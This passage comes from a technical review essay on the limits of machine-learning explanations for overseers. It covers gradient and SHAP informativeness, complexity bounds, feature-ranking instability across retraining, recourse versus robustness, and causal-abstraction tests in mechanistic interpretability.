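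|f(x) − f(x₀) − s·(x − x₀)| ≤ (β/2)·(x − x₀)².

If the slope s is positive, any increase in x smaller than 2s/β is certain to raise the output above f(x₀). With a slope of 1, this distance is 2 when β is 1, but only 0.02 when β is 100. How simple the model must be therefore depends on how far from x₀ the overseer wants to draw conclusions. The same applies to counterfactuals. If the sign of the score determines the label and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, every input less than 0.2/L away from a counterfactual with score −0.2 has the same label as that counterfactual.

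Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a guarantee of local stability, which is a limit on how fast the gradient changes within a stated radius of x₀. The overseer therefore doesn't need a curvature bound for the whole model. A developer could supply the guarantee with each explanation, but the overseer would need some reason to believe it.

### Collecting and checking explanations

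If one explanation is uninformative in the table's first column, any finite number of them is too, because the same small repairs can be made around each explained input. The exception is overlapping anchors, since two imperfect anchors can combine into a perfect one. Averaging SHAP scores over a dataset may therefore fail to show how a model behaves as a whole.

An overseer might instead audit the explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations Is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) concludes that this is difficult. One reason is that cases that test a given explanation can be rare. Suppose an explanation applies only when each of ten independent features falls within a range that holds a tenth of the data. Only one case in ten billion meets all ten conditions, so an auditor who sees only ordinary cases would need about ten billion of them to expect a single one that tests the explanation.

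An auditor who can choose the inputs can test an explanation much more effectively. If the explanation is wrong on at least 1% of the region it covers, 300 random inputs from that region have about a 95% chance of exposing the error. The same sample would probably miss an error confined to one input in a million.

### What the definition misses

An explanation that is uninformative by Günther and colleagues' definition can still support reliable conclusions about the model beyond the prediction itself, although they argue that it cannot. For example, an anchor with 99.9% precision is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because for any sample, and any labels given to its points, some tree has this precision and produces those labels. But that tree is chosen to fit the sample. In practice the model is fixed before new cases arrive, so a random new case that satisfies the anchor's rule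 has a 99.9% chance of getting the expected label, however deep the tree is. SHAP scores likewise reveal the model's average output. Under the definition, an explanation is informative only if it excludes something with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work.

"Informative" is also a weak term here, because an explanation need only have a nonzero probability of excluding something. For SHAP and trees of depth K, the proof uses a sample of at least about 2^K points, arranged so that the tree needs all its leaves to fit them. At depth 20, that is about a million points in a very unlikely arrangement. The theorem covers every real tree because every real tree has finite depth, but an overseer could not use this proof to predict anything.

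### How long is an explanation of the whole model?

Overseers might prefer a short description of everything the model does. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats such an explanation as a function g that approximates the model f. Its length is its Kolmogorov complexity K(g), the number of bits in the shortest program that computes g. The complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, g and f differ on at least one input. The proof is that if they agreed everywhere, the program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

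This theorem does not limit how often or how badly the explanation fails. Rao also considers random functions of n yes-or-no features, which have 2ⁿ possible inputs, and claims a stronger result. For nearly every such function, Rao claims, all explanations of up to about 2ⁿ − n bits are wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. The stated limit is too high, and the proof supports only about 0.18·2ⁿ bits. By a standard result in coding theory, about 0.19·2ⁿ bits are enough to get three quarters of the outputs right. So even for a random function, an overseer who accepts errors on a quarter of inputs can use an explanation about 80% shorter than the full table of outputs.

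Smoothness helps less with global explanations than with local ones. Suppose f has d features between 0 and 1 and changes by at most L per unit of distance. Rao divides the inputs into a grid of small cells and records one output for each. For an error of at most δ everywhere, the required length is of order

(L/δ)^d · log(L/δ).

With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, this method needs 5 cells for one feature, 64 for two and about 1.1 trillion for ten.

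A better method might need far fewer bits, so Rao also states that a k-bit explanation has a worst-case error of at least a constant times L/2^(k/d). As stated, this lower bound cannot hold for every function, because a constant function has a short, exact explanation. Even for the hardest functions, it implies only that the explanation's length grows in proportion to d.

A counting argument shows that, in the worst case, the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of features. Splitting each of ten features into four intervals gives 4¹⁰ cells, about a million. A function can either rise to 0.125 or dip to −0.125 at the centre of each cell, so there are about 2 to the power of a million such functions. Any two of them differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no single explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Each function therefore needs its own explanation, and at least one explanation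 must be about a million bits long. Many other functions of ten features, such as linear ones, are easy to describe.

Rao argues that local explanations avoid this growth, with a length of order log(Lr/δ) in a ball of radius r. The proof works when r is at most δ/L, but there the constant f(x₀) is accurate enough, so the explanation only repeats the prediction. For larger balls, the proof describes a program that returns a different constant in each part of the ball, but does not count the bits needed to store those constants. A gradient with a bound β on the curvature stays accurate over a greater distance. With L = 1, β = 1 and a permitted error δ of 0.1, the prediction alone is accurate to a distance of 0.1 and the gradient to about 0.45.

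Rao concludes from these limits that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error at once. This is a problem for a rule that requires a short and accurate copy of every model. A rule that requires the reasons for one decision, or proof of one property, may still be feasible.

### Performance and the length of explanations

Suzuki and Wang add the model's performance to the conflict. They read the inequality given earlier as a "quadrilemma", in which four conditions cannot all hold:

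- The environment is complex, meaning that C(Y|X), the Kolmogorov complexity of the correct output given the input, has a large expected value.
- The system performs well, meaning that the expected value of −log Q(Y|X) is small because the system gives correct outputs a high probability.
- The explanation is interpretable to humans.
- The explanation is completely faithful in their strict sense, which covers every output probability.

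Interpretability is hard to define, so the impossibility proof uses shortness instead. A short explanation can still be baffling, but shortness is necessary because a person can't take in an explanation that is too long, and an impossibility proof only has to show that one necessary condition fails. The theorem also covers explanations that are long but repetitive. A million repetitions of "01" are easy to understand, but they have a very short description, which the theorem would rule out.

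The proof outlined earlier needs a way to specify the correct output in about −log Q(y|x) bits. One way is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible output, with lengths equal to the probabilities the system assigns. A point inside the correct output's segment identifies that output, and the longer the segment, the fewer digits are needed to specify such a point. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can draw the same segments and decode the point.

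Suzuki and Wang use a model's own weights to show how long a complete explanation can be. Together, the weights and the model's code are a completely faithful explanation. At four bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits. They estimate that a person reading day and night gets through about 4 billion bits of English a year.

The theorem does not rule out a much shorter explanation of such a model. The bound is trivial for yes-or-no answers, and even for a one-page answer it never requires an explanation much longer than a page, because a program can contain the answer and print it.

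The bound is stronger if we apply it to many inputs at once. Suppose a system has learned a million random seven-digit phone numbers and gives each correct number a probability of 1/2. The numbers contain about 23 million bits, and the system's uncertainty accounts for one million of them. Its complete explanation must therefore contain about 22 million bits, or some 3 million characters, which would take about 48 hours to read at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume. Random outputs do not always require a long explanation. Coin flips are complex but also unpredictable, so "every sequence is equally likely" completely explains the best possible system for predicting them.

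### Is this only a loss of information?

The complexity gap theorem follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, so it adds little to the already obvious point that every summary leaves something out. Suzuki and Wang's result adds more, because it connects the amount left out to how much the model has learned. Günther and colleagues' result goes furthest beyond the obvious point, because it is not about length. A gradient and a curvature bound can both be short, and together they support conclusions that a million gradients alone do not.

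Researchers had doubts about complete faithfulness before these proofs. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) observed that critics tend to refute explanation methods with counterexamples, and judged that methods were unlikely to be strictly faithful soon, if at all. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) noted that faithfulness and simplicity no longer conflict when the model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. For small models, size may matter little. In *Evolving Explanations* (2026), which studied verbal explanations of formulas with 3 to 17 components, a formula's size correlated at only 0.28 with the complexity of the explanation it needed.

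Suzuki and Wang's advice to explain only the parts that matter is reasonable for the phone directory. An overseer can ignore the individual entries and ask how often the system is right and whether it ever reveals a private number. The advice is harder to follow when nobody knows which parts matter. If a payment system behaves normally except when a memo contains a certain phrase, a short explanation could be right on all but one input in a million and still omit the only fact the overseer needs. The theorem doesn't help here because Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work.

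It is better to ask for a short statement that is exactly true of a complicated model. "The system never approves a payment above 10,000 without two signatures" may hold for a model with billions of parameters. An anchor with 100% precision is also such a statement, so it is informative for trees of any depth. The limits on length do not rule out these statements. They are hard to prove, however, because random tests can show that exceptions are rare but not that there are none.

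### Are frontier models smooth enough?

The answer is unknown for the large language models that overseers worry about most. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave text and language models to future research. The evidence they cite from image classification is encouraging but limited. Classifiers trained to resist small changes in the input often have gradients that people can interpret, unlike the noisy gradients common in ordinary classifiers. Some researchers also train networks whose output is guaranteed to change by no more than the input does.

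Rao notes that neural networks with bounded weights and suitable activation functions have some finite L, but it may be too large to be useful. The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the bounds for the individual layers. If each of 100 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.1, the product is about 13,800. A score of 0.2 would then guarantee its label only within a distance of about 0.000015. The network may be far smoother than this, but the overseer would need proof of a tighter bound to rely on that.

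For text, the overseer must also decide what counts as a small change. Adding "not" to an instruction changes one word but should often reverse the response. If distance is the number of changed words, a good language model cannot be smooth everywhere. A useful guarantee would have to cover specific kinds of change that should leave the response the same, such as paraphrases or different names.

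## Can an explanation survive retraining and small changes of input?

The theorems so far concern one model at a time. But engineers often retrain a model on the same data with a new random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The new model can be as accurate as the old one but rank its features differently. Two nearly identical applicants can also get very different explanations from the same model. Overseers would like explanations to be stable in both cases, and a separate theorem limits each kind of stability.

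### Why retraining can reverse a ranking

Caraker and colleagues study collinear (correlated) features. Each feature gets one score for the whole model, such as its average absolute SHAP value over many inputs. They prove that no ranking of such features can at once follow each model's scores (faithfulness), stay the same after retraining (stability) and avoid ties (ranking completeness).

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that among models that are about equally good, one scores feature j above feature k and another scores k above j. The property is named after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The proof takes four lines and uses two such models, f and f′.

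1. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. By completeness, it orders j and k, say with j on top.
2. By stability, it has j on top for f′ too.
3. But f′ scores k higher, so faithfulness to f′ requires k on top, a contradiction.
4. If the ranking had k on top instead, the same argument with f would contradict it.

Faithfulness to f requires ranking j above k, and faithfulness to f′ requires ranking k above j, so no single ranking is faithful to both, even if ties are allowed. The impossibility therefore doesn't depend on completeness. The paper's slogan, "pick two", makes sense only under a weaker faithfulness that lets a ranking tie two features but never put the lower-scored one above the other. A stable ranking can then be faithful by tying j and k.

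Caraker and colleagues' "design space" theorem divides the possible methods of ranking features into two families. Rankings from a single model are complete but unstable, and averages over many models are stable but contain ties. They write that there is no third option, but a fixed order, such as alphabetical, is both stable and complete. When two features are equally important, a fixed order contradicts half of the models, so a tie is usually better. A fixed order might still suit an overseer whose rules require a single top reason.

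### Where the Rashomon property comes from

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a Rashomon set as all models in a class whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. Caraker and colleagues' formal definition of the Rashomon property does not require the models to be accurate. Without that requirement the property means little, because a bad model can rank features in any order.

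A separate argument in their paper fills the gap. Suppose two features are statistically interchangeable, meaning that swapping them throughout the data would leave every pattern intact. For any model that relies more on the first feature, there is another that reads each feature in place of the other. This second model is equally accurate on average but relies more on the second feature.

Exact symmetry is not necessary if the overseer tolerates a small loss of accuracy. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂ plus noise with variance 1, and the features have variance 1 and correlation 0.95. The best model gives both features a weight of 1 and has a mean squared error of 1. A model with weights 1.2 and 0.8 and a model with weights 0.8 and 1.2 both have an error of 1.004. If the features were uncorrelated, these two models would each have an error of 1.08.

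### How often rankings flip

In Caraker and colleagues' credit example, SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrainings and the debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. The reason a lender gives a refused applicant would then depend on the random seed used in training.

Their own tests found less instability. In synthetic credit data where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, the order flipped 8% of the time. In real data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs they found was unstable. For a ranking to be unstable, correlated features must also matter about equally. In a standard breast cancer dataset, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. Their order flipped in 48% of cases, close to the maximum of 50% expected for two interchangeable features. Another pair had a correlation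 of 0.82 but unequal importance, and flipped in 2% of cases.

On the same data, the flip rate was above 10% for 87% of feature pairs in neural networks, compared with 37% in boosted trees. Some of the flips came from using a different test set for each seed, and with a fixed test set the figure for trees fell to 23%. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights, the order of the data or the units randomly switched off during training. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally produced the least agreement on the top features, even between networks that predicted the same class.

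To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate over 10%. They describe this in their introduction as a change in the "most important feature", but the survey counted any correlated pair.

They consider 68% a lower bound because the survey had little statistical power. In some places they put the power at 32%, which is the chance that a pair with a true flip rate of 10% registers as unstable across 20 models. In others they put it at about 60%, which is the chance for a pair with a rate of 15%. But a pair with a rate of 5% also has a 7.5% chance of registering as unstable, so a dataset with 50 such pairs would count as unstable about 98% of the time if the pairs were independent. The true share could therefore be higher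 or lower than 68%.

### How lopsided the scores are

How far apart the scores of two collinear features are depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Whichever feature the first tree picks accounts for most of the information the two share, leaving the other with a fraction 1 − ρ² of its variance, where ρ is the correlation. Caraker and colleagues derive from this that the first feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's. They also counted how often real boosted trees split on each feature. Under their assumptions, the split counts have the same ratio as the scores.

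| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Measured, one split per tree | Measured, depth 3 | Measured, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The prediction fails at high correlations, where it matters most. A corrected formula, 1/(1 − αρ²) with α about 0.6, fits trees with one split much better, but its value never exceeds 2.5.

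For Lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, the paper gives an infinite ratio at any positive correlation, on the grounds that Lasso keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the rest. This is too strong, because Lasso gives two features equal weights if they have equal true effects, their correlation is below 1, and there is enough data. In random forests the trees are independent, so the first choices even out and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The order can still flip, because even a ratio of 1.01 in either direction decides a ranking. An overseer can see from the scores that the two features are nearly equal, but not from the ranking alone.

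Caraker and colleagues checked their theory in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The core theorem assumes nothing about models except the Rashomon property. The ratio for boosting also depends on axioms about how often trees split on each feature. Lean verified that the ratio follows from those axioms, but it cannot verify that real trees satisfy them, and the table shows that they often don't. The checking also exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms.

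### Averaging over many models

As a workaround, Caraker and colleagues recommend training several models with different seeds, averaging each feature's SHAP scores over them, and reporting a tie when two averages are too close to separate. The deployed model and its predictions stay the same. Their full method, DASH, also selects models that differ from one another, but a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), found that averaging over seeds alone removes most of the first feature's advantage when the underlying relationship is linear.

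Let Δ be the gap between two features' average scores over all possible training runs, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from run to run. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a single model reverses the true order with probability Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Averaging divides σ by √M, so the probability of a reversal falls to Φ(−Δ√M/σ). Keeping it to 5% requires

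M ≥ 2.71 · σ²/Δ².

If the gap is half of σ, a single model gets the order wrong 31% of the time, and 11 models are enough. If the gap is a tenth of σ, the overseer needs 271 models. If the gap is zero, adding models doesn't help, because the two averages are still equally likely to fall in either order, so the overseer needs the rule for declaring ties.

Caraker and colleagues advise averaging over at least 25 models, which brought the flip rate below 1% in one synthetic experiment and from 16–19% down to 3–4% in another. Real data can require more models. With 25, one pair of monthly bills in Taiwanese credit-card data still flipped 16% of the time, and the perimeter and area measurements flipped 30% of the time. Perimeter and area need about 120 models, according to the formula. The paper reports no flips with 50, but only 50 models were available, so every average presumably used the same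 50.

Their test for ties divides the average gap by its standard error and declares a tie if the result is below 1.96. They treat the ranking of any other pair as stable, but a result of 1.96 or more means only that the order of the averages is probably right. By their own formula, if 25 models give a result of 1.96, a single model still reverses the order about 35% of the time.

The retrained models must also differ from one another. XGBoost, the boosting program in most of these experiments, returns the same model for every seed unless it samples rows or columns at random. By default it uses all rows and columns, although the paper gives the default as sampling 80% of rows. The paper's sample code changes only the seed, so running it would produce 25 identical models and a result of perfect stability.

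### What this means for one deployed model

An explanation can be faithful to a particular model even if it would change when the model is retrained with a different seed. If the deployed credit model gives income a higher score than the debt ratio, a ranking with income first is faithful to that model, and anyone who recalculates the scores exactly will get the same order. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes the whole set of good models, not a single deployed one.

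Instability does undermine claims about the data or the training procedure. A medical study cannot conclude from one model that a tumour's perimeter predicts cancer better than its area. A bank that retrains every month cannot conclude from a new ranking that its borrowers have changed.

The average has the opposite weakness, because it describes many models, most of which are never used to assess anyone. Suppose the deployed model gives income a score of 0.6 and the debt ratio 0.2, while an equally good model does the reverse. The average is 0.4 for each. Caraker and colleagues suggest that the lender tell refused applicants that the two are jointly the main risk factors. This would mislead an applicant who was assessed only with the deployed model. It would be better to give that model's own reasons and disclose that retraining might change them. The disclosure matters because, in Caraker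 and colleagues' simulation of 6,602 refused applicants, 43% would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

The same distinction applies to audits for proxy discrimination, which check whether a model relies on a feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for race. Suppose an auditor flags any model that ranks postcode above income. If the two features are collinear and equally important on average, the auditor will flag half of all newly trained models. Caraker and colleagues conclude that such audits are "provably unreliable" and recommend auditing an average over many models. However, their theorem's stated condition doesn't guarantee a 50% chance that the ranking reverses, because it allows a gap in importance of more than one σ. With a gap of one σ, their formula gives a 16% chance.

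Two auditors who examine the same deployed model in the same way will agree. If that model relies heavily on postcode, the lender can't defend it by pointing out that another random seed would have produced one that doesn't. Averaging feature importance across retrained models could hide the problem, because postcode and income can tie on average even if the deployed model uses postcode almost exclusively. The average is useful for checking whether a lender's training procedure tends to produce models that favour postcode. To check the deployed model, the auditor can change applicants' postcodes, leave everything else alone, and count how many decisions change. This also avoids assuming that a lower-ranked feature has little effect, since a feature ranked second can still decide many cases.

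### Similar people, opposite advice

Explanations can also be unstable when the model stays fixed and only the input changes. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) studies this case. It treats an attribution as an arrow that shows a person which way to change their features, where the person can move by at most a distance δ. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if the arrow points towards a successful change whenever one is within reach. The arrow's length doesn't matter, except that it can be zero only if the person is already satisfied. The method is robust if the arrow changes continuously with the input.

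The theorem holds for any δ and almost any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. For each combination of δ and goal, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust. The theorem also covers counterfactual explanations, because the step from a person's features to the counterfactual counts as an attribution.

One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let x be the difference in brightness, and let the model's score be f(x) = x². Suppose a user wants to raise the score by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2.

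- Lowering x works for everyone with x ≤ 0.75. At 0.75, for example, moving to −1.25 raises the score from 0.5625 to 1.5625.
- By symmetry, raising x works for everyone with x ≥ −0.75.
- The arrow must therefore point down when x is below −0.75 and up when x is above 0.75. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between. But every user in between has a way to succeed, so a zero arrow is not allowed.

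The failure can be confined to a single input. SmoothGrad gives the arrow 2x, which points the right way everywhere except at x = 0. Near 0, though, the arrow is so short that a user might take it for no advice. If every arrow must have a length of at least c to be useful, the arrow has to jump by at least 2c somewhere. A counterfactual explanation that gives the smallest sufficient change jumps at 0, from lowering x by about 1 for a user just below 0 to raising it by about 1 for a user just above.

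Fokkema and colleagues favor recourse over robustness when the two conflict. This seems right, because both of those users get advice that works, while a user at 0 with a perfectly smooth explanation gets no useful advice. In their experiment, SHAP, LIME and gradient methods all gave flat maps for one rejected picture, and following them would not have changed the score.

### When recourse and robustness are compatible

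For a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues characterise exactly when both properties are possible together. Leaving aside people who are already satisfied, everyone who has recourse must be divisible into an "up" group and a "down" group that do not touch, and each person must be able to succeed by moving in their group's direction. The example above fails this condition because any such division has a point where the groups meet.

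The conflict disappears if users can make only smaller changes. If they can change x by only 1 and want to gain 2, lowering x works only for x ≤ −0.5 and raising it only for x ≥ 0.5. Nobody in between has recourse, so the arrow can pass through zero there. Allowing larger changes can also remove the conflict. Suppose the website accepts any picture with a brightness difference of at least 1 in either direction, and users can change x by 2. "Raise x" then works for every rejected picture. The characterisation extends to several features if each person can change only one of them.

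When people can change several features together, both properties hold under a simpler condition, which is that the accepted region is convex. This means that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside the region. Every rejected input then has a single nearest accepted input, which shifts gradually as the rejected input changes. A linear credit model meets this condition, but a model that rejects everything inside a circle does not. The centre of the circle is equally close to every point on the edge, so the nearest-point explanation changes abruptly as the input crosses the centre.

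The remaining option is to give people more than one direction. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) allows an explanation to be a set of counterfactuals. Under its definition, a method is robust if the distance between the sets for two nearby inputs is at most proportional to the distance between the inputs. According to the paper, even this may be impossible to satisfy. If users in the brightness example get a list of all workable directions, everyone near 0 learns that they can go either way, so neighbours there no longer get opposite advice. The list still changes abruptly at 0.75, where lowering x stops being enough, but users on both sides of that point can succeed by raising x.

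## Does looking inside the network avoid these limits?

The explanations considered so far describe how a model's output depends on its input. Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain how the network computes that output by studying its activations, the numbers its internal units produce. An overseer who knew which algorithm a network follows could predict how it would handle new cases. But the overseer would need evidence that the network follows that algorithm and not another with the same outputs.

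### Swapping values between two runs

Causal abstraction is a formal standard for such evidence. Under this standard, a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

Psychologists have given children and chimpanzees a task with two pairs of symbols, x1 and x2, and x3 and x4. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm sets B1 to 1 if x1 = x2, sets B2 to 1 if x3 = x4, and answers yes if B1 = B2. Suppose the symbols are 0 or 1, and a small network computes u = |x1 − x2| and v = |x3 − x4| and answers yes if u = v.

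To test whether u plays the role of B1, we take a base input, (1,1,0,0), and a source input, (1,0,0,0). The algorithm and the network both output yes on the base. We then rerun the algorithm on the base but set B1 to its value on the source, 0, and the output changes to no. Setting u to its source value, 1, changes the network's output to no as well. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the two outputs match after the swap. Across all 256 pairs, u scores 100%. A researcher who mistook v for B1 would get matching outputs on 128 pairs, or 50%, which is no better than guessing.

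Trained networks seldom keep a variable in a single unit. If this network stored u + v and u − v instead, u would have to be recovered as half their sum. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that recodes the activations. They swap part of the recoded vector and convert the result back. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to maximize IIA and normally allows only rotations.

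### A map that does the work itself

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes trivial if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Every algorithm for a task is then an exact match for every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- The network is input-injective, meaning that different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
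- At every layer, some activation vector produces each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable of the algorithm a place in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The paper's abstract claims the result for any network and any algorithm, but an exact match requires the last condition. If the source and the base are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the network must already give the right answer.

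For an algorithm with one inner variable, the proof goes as follows.

1. Choose a map under which every single coordinate of the recoded vector identifies the input. Such a map exists because each activation vector comes from only one input, and there are more real numbers than inputs.
2. Let one coordinate stand for the variable. A swap puts the source's value there and leaves the base's values in the other coordinates, a mixture that no single input produces.
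3. The mixture identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would answer after the swap.
4. Some activation vector makes the network give that answer, and so do uncountably many vectors around it. Let the map convert the mixture back into one that is not yet in use. There are only countably many mixtures, so the supply never runs out.

The map is then a lookup table for the algorithm's answers, and the network only turns the chosen vector into an output. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

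This argument depends on input-injectivity. The small network above lacks it, because the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) both give u = 0. No map could align its hidden layer with an algorithm that stores x1 and compares it with x2 later, since the layer no longer contains x2. Language models appear to be injective. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformers, the standard design for language models, almost surely give different prompts different activations, both before and after training. The proof assumes unrounded numbers, but they also found no two prompts with the same activations in billions of tests on six models.

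### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether trainable maps could achieve such matches in practice. In one task, a language model reads a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and must continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. They tested models from Pythia, a family of small open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

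With a flexible map, IIA reached 100% at every model size, even when the weights were random and the model had learned nothing. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still align them, though less accurately after training than before. The largest model began to master the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout that model's training, while one- and two-layer maps reached perfect IIA only later. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their IIA rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

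The other main experiment used the task with two pairs of symbols, where each symbol was a list of four numbers. In a trained three-layer network, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which seemed to show where the network kept the comparisons. Flexible maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, so the pattern disappeared. They also scored over 80% on a random network. But no map got much above 50% for an algorithm that copies x1 and computes the answer from it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small.

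An overseer therefore can't conclude much from a high IIA without running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search reaches 100% there too, the map alone can account for the whole result.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps can fail, so a claim based on them is testable, but they may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly. Sufficiently flexible maps find every variable, including ones the network doesn't use. The paper gives no rule for how much flexibility to allow.

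### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can match a network to an algorithm the network doesn't follow. The map needs a separating direction, along which the activations differ according to some feature of the input, and a steering direction, along which pushing the activations changes the output. If the groups of activations are far enough apart and compact enough, an invertible linear map can connect the two directions even if the network never connects them.

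The main example is two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The candidate algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether to carry, and adjusts the tens digit. In a simplified version, a variable c is 1 if the sum needs a carry and −1 if not, but the network never uses c to compute the answer. A second variable, t, is 0 on ordinary inputs. Pushing t above 1/2 raises the answer by 10, and pushing it below −1/2 lowers the answer by 10.

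The pair (c, t) can be recoded as (c, t − c/2), which is a linear and invertible change. Swapping the first coordinate and converting back sets t to half the source's c minus half the base's c. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping the first coordinate from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 sets t to −1. The answer falls from 91 to 81, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted result, even though the original calculation did not use c.

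In Llama, rotations alone could not align the carry, but a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates could. In the resulting plane, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that steered the answer. Deleting the plane from the activations lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the network hardly needed the supposed carry variable, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The researchers could also make the carry signal change answers by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do. For the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, a variable that a model does use, a single direction could both separate the inputs and steer the verb.

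### Many explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They define an explanation as a circuit, the part of the network responsible for a behaviour, plus a mapping from its activations to an algorithm's variables. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria. Two explanations of the same behaviour are incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

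The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, and checked every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for places where the network might implement them, and found 159 mappings with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

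As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one such mapping. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, so richer tasks may leave fewer to choose from. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

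These counts probably overstate the problem for an overseer. A network with spare units may contain the same algorithm twice, and the definition treats the two copies as incompatible explanations. A more serious problem is that two different algorithms both scored 100% on the same network, so the overseer can't tell which intermediate results the network computes. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

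### Which interventions should count?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem of Sutter and colleagues but still defend causal abstraction. They argue that a network that passes the test does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map shows how to control the network as if it ran that algorithm. They treat whether this explains the network's behaviour as a separate question.

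Geiger and colleagues give the example of a system for the two-pair task that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four symbols. It never computes whether the second pair matches. But the answer and the first comparison together determine the second comparison, so a one-to-one recoding turns the system into the algorithm with B1 and B2. To set B1 to 1, the researcher must then change a number and also rewire the answer unit so that it compares only the second pair. Geiger and colleagues permit such interventions as long as changing one variable doesn't change the others, but they doubt that the algorithm is a good explanation of how this system succeeds.

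They propose judging explanations by how well they predict behaviour on new inputs. This test can expose lookup tables. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues, where variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in another currency. But the false carry variable worked on sums held out from training, so success on new inputs does not prove that the network uses a variable.

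Another proposal is to keep the swapped activations realistic. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which is outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods produce unnatural activations. Some are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others can activate pathways that the network does not normally use. Grant and colleagues train linear maps with a penalty that keeps swapped activations closer to natural ones. This is sensible, but it would not block the theorem for unrestricted maps, because near any natural activation vector that clearly produces the required answer there are uncountably many others that also produce it, and the lookup table can use those.

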